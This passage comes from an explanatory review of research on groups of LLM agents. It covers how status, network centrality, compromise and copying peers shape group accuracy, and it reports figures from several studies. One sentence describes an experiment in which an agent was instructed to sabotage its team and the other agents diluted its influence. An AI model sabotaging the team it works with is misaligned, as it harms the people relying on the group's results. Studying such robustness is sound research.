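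| | In line with competence | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | +0.58 | +0.04 | −0.51 |
| Top agent's share of influence | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.5 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | +5.0 | −1.9 | −5.4 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +1.9 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | +3.9 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

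Influence was about equally concentrated in the best and worst arrangements, so concentration alone does not explain the difference in their results. That difference persisted in groups of 2 to 16 agents. Influence unrelated to competence lowered accuracy on four of the five tests.

The published intervals are probably too narrow. The gain of 3.9 points on ALFWorld, for example, has an interval of 3.5 to 4.3. An interval that narrow would require about 9,000 independent attempts, but ALFWorld's usual test sets contain fewer than 300 tasks, and Das and Roy ran each condition five times.

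The experiment also shows only what happens when someone who already knows the agents' accuracy assigns influence. In groups that mixed models or reasoning styles but had no assigned ranks, the correlation between influence and competence was only 0.12 to 0.18, and changes in accuracy ranged from −0.7 to +2.0 points.

### Status matters most when evidence is weak

Das and Roy investigated why reversed influence does harm by keeping the evidence in a message the same and changing only the sender's status. The table gives the probability that the receiving agent moved towards the sender's answer.

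| Evidence | Low-status sender | High-status sender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, correct | 0.80 | 0.87 | +0.07 |
| Weak, correct | 0.55 | 0.73 | +0.18 |
| Weak, incorrect | 0.16 | 0.42 | +0.26 |
| Strong, incorrect | 0.08 | 0.22 | +0.14 |

Most agents accepted strong, correct evidence regardless of who sent it, so high status could raise acceptance only a little. This ceiling doesn't fully explain why status had less effect on strong evidence, because high status multiplied the odds of accepting weak, incorrect evidence by 3.8 and strong, correct evidence by only 1.7. Agents were therefore worse at telling good evidence from bad when the sender had high status.

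Das and Roy tested a remedy they call evidence-gated updating, which limits how far an agent moves towards an influential source when the evidence conflicts with that source. With this limit, accuracy was close to that of agents working alone: 0.3 points lower on GSM8K, 1.0 higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.2 lower on GPQA. The remedy prevented most of the damage from misplaced influence, but on the first two tests it helped much less than giving influence to the right agents did.

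### A confident agent at the centre

An agent's position in a network can matter even if all the agents are equally capable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, varied how widely agents spread their attention. Each source j has a score sⱼ for a given reader, which depends on how much the reader sees of it and how central it is. The reader's attention to that source is proportional to

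sⱼ^(1/β),

where β is the width of attention. With scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top source gets 81 per cent of the attention at β = 0.3, 50 per cent at β = 1 and 39 per cent at β = 3. The exponent 1/β works like the sensitivity to prestige in Morgan and colleagues' model, where high values let one agent take over.

In one test, 24 copies of the same model each held a different clue to a problem, and the researchers placed a confident agent with a wrong answer at the hub. With narrow attention, the group followed the hub. Widening attention raised accuracy by 64 percentage points. When the researchers removed the misleading agent, accuracy no longer collapsed under narrow attention, so narrow attention did harm here because it favoured that agent.

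In another of their tests, agents had to choose colours so that no two neighbours in a network matched, and some agents ran on a larger, more capable model than others. Placing the more capable agents at the centre instead of the edge reduced the number of clashes by 1.5 in groups of 8 and by 10.6 in groups of 50.

Liu and colleagues propose preventing herding with a "price" that rises whenever an agent receives more than an equal share of attention. Applied fully, this gives every agent the same influence, which protects a group from a bad hub but would also remove a good hub's extra influence.

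### Compromising with the expert

When nobody assigns influence, agents tend to compromise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents talked for four rounds and then took a majority vote. In one exercise, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent had received the correct ranking and the reasons for it. The team's error was still 79 per cent larger than that agent's error when it worked alone.

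Telling the team who the expert was hardly helped, as the error was still 82 per cent larger. In a similar exercise about a yacht fire, the figures were 56 and 59 per cent. In a third task, choosing a student president, naming the expert reduced the excess error from 99 to 74 per cent. All these figures are uncertain by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their experts because members sought compromises instead of deferring. In one conversation about the Moon, the expert explained why a heating unit was not very useful there, and another agent responded by proposing a compromise position for it. In two of the three tasks, teams whose members proposed more compromises fell further short of the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more did better. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, since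 harder discussions might produce more of both. But compromise could also explain why larger teams, which have more non-experts to accommodate, fell further behind.

This tendency to compromise resembles the equality bias that Mahmoodi and colleagues found in people. Pappu and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may contribute to it, but did not test this. Compromise also helped when one agent was told to sabotage the team. The others diluted its influence too, and performance barely fell.

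### Finding the expert can also be the problem

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five harder tests. Here the expert could change from question to question. The last column shows the accuracy of an ideal team that answers correctly whenever at least one of its members can.

| Test | Best single agent | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one agent right |
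|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that did not know who their expert was fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of the ideal team. The paper instead describes these figures as how far teams fall short of their best member, even when they know who the expert is. Except on MATH-500, teams without that knowledge scored within two points of the best single agent, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions.

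Teams that were told which agent was the expert scored higher than the best single agent on four of the five tests. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the ideal team. Failing to identify the expert was therefore a large part of the problem on these tests, whereas teams in the survival exercises mainly failed to use an expert they had already identified. A real team could not get this help, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which agent to name.

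### Agents that choose whom to copy

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) came closer to testing free choice. In its first experiment, ten copies of a model played a game with 25 options, each with an unknown average payoff. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could look at one peer's last choice and payoff before choosing an option.

When GPT-OSS-20B agents copied an option, it was better than anything they had found themselves in 93 per cent of comparable cases. Yet agents that could copy earned 21 per cent less than agents that played alone, because they soon settled on a few options and stopped trying others. Agents using two other models earned about the same whether or not they could copy. The information from peers was useful, since a simple statistical rule earned more when it could learn from them. Requiring agents to sometimes try new options increased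 exploration, but those that could copy still had no reliable advantage over those that could not.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports a similar gap between language models and simpler methods. In its networked search task, standard optimisation algorithms reached final payoffs of 97 to 100, while language-model agents with default settings reached 84 to 91. The type of agent affected payoffs more than the shape of the network did.

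In the second experiment by Jha and colleagues, agents in groups of five wrote their own instructions for answering questions with several strict requirements. Over 49 rounds, each agent could revise its instructions or copy a peer's. Attention concentrated on a few peers, mostly those at the top of the list, although they scored no better than the others. The order never changed, so the agents may simply have favoured the first names.

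The instructions also centralised. In groups running GPT-OSS-120B, the five final versions descended from an average of one early revision, compared with nearly five when agents worked alone. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 2.3 in groups and 5 alone. Groups running either model were not clearly more accurate than solo agents that had processed the same amount of text while learning.

The experiment shows that a group can come to depend on very few sources even when none of them is much better than the rest. It doesn't show that agents would overlook a much better peer, because there were hardly any such peers. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, and peers' scores typically differed by only one to three percentage points. Agents also saw a peer's score only after choosing to look at its work.

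### Ties that change with performance

Some systems adjust ties by past success, but they follow a rule their designers wrote. In *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), agents pass tasks or parts of tasks to one another. After each task, the system updates the weights of the ties the agents used, in the same way that Ito and colleagues' simulated agents updated their records of sources. It then removes ties whose weight falls below a threshold. Accuracy on a set of reasoning problems was 86 per cent after a training phase and 76 per cent without one. But the agents also stored examples of tasks they had solved, so the gain can't be credited to the changing ties alone. Yang and colleagues show a network of five agents whose ties became unequal, but they don't measure how centralised it was.

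*Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which agents grade their neighbours' answers. A central controller, rather than the agents themselves, then decides who listens to whom, favouring agents with good grades. In simulations, this worked better than favouring agents for their position in the network.

Agents have more freedom in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), where they decide how much to communicate in a growing network. As its title indicates, popular agents attract more ties, but they may not be the most accurate. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), eight agents can keep or drop neighbours between rounds, but they play a cooperation game, so a good neighbour is generous but not necessarily accurate.

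None of these studies repeats the scatter-plot experiment with AI agents. A repeat would also have to shuffle the order of names, to rule out a preference for those at the top of the list. Because the experiment changes who has the best information halfway through, a repeat would show whether the agents followed accuracy or kept their first choices.

### When people consult the same AI

These experiments also don't put people and AI agents in the same group. In a mixed group, an AI system could become a hub simply because everyone consults it, and it would then pose the same problem as a strong member whom everyone follows. If twelve people with a typical error of 10 each gave a system with a typical error of 5 the weight that is best for their own estimate (0.8), the error of the group's mean would rise from 2.9 to 4.0, assuming independent and unbiased errors.

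The error of the group's mean would be lowest, at 2.5, if each person gave the system a weight of only 0.25. People's tendency to discount advice could therefore help such a group, even though it makes each member less accurate.
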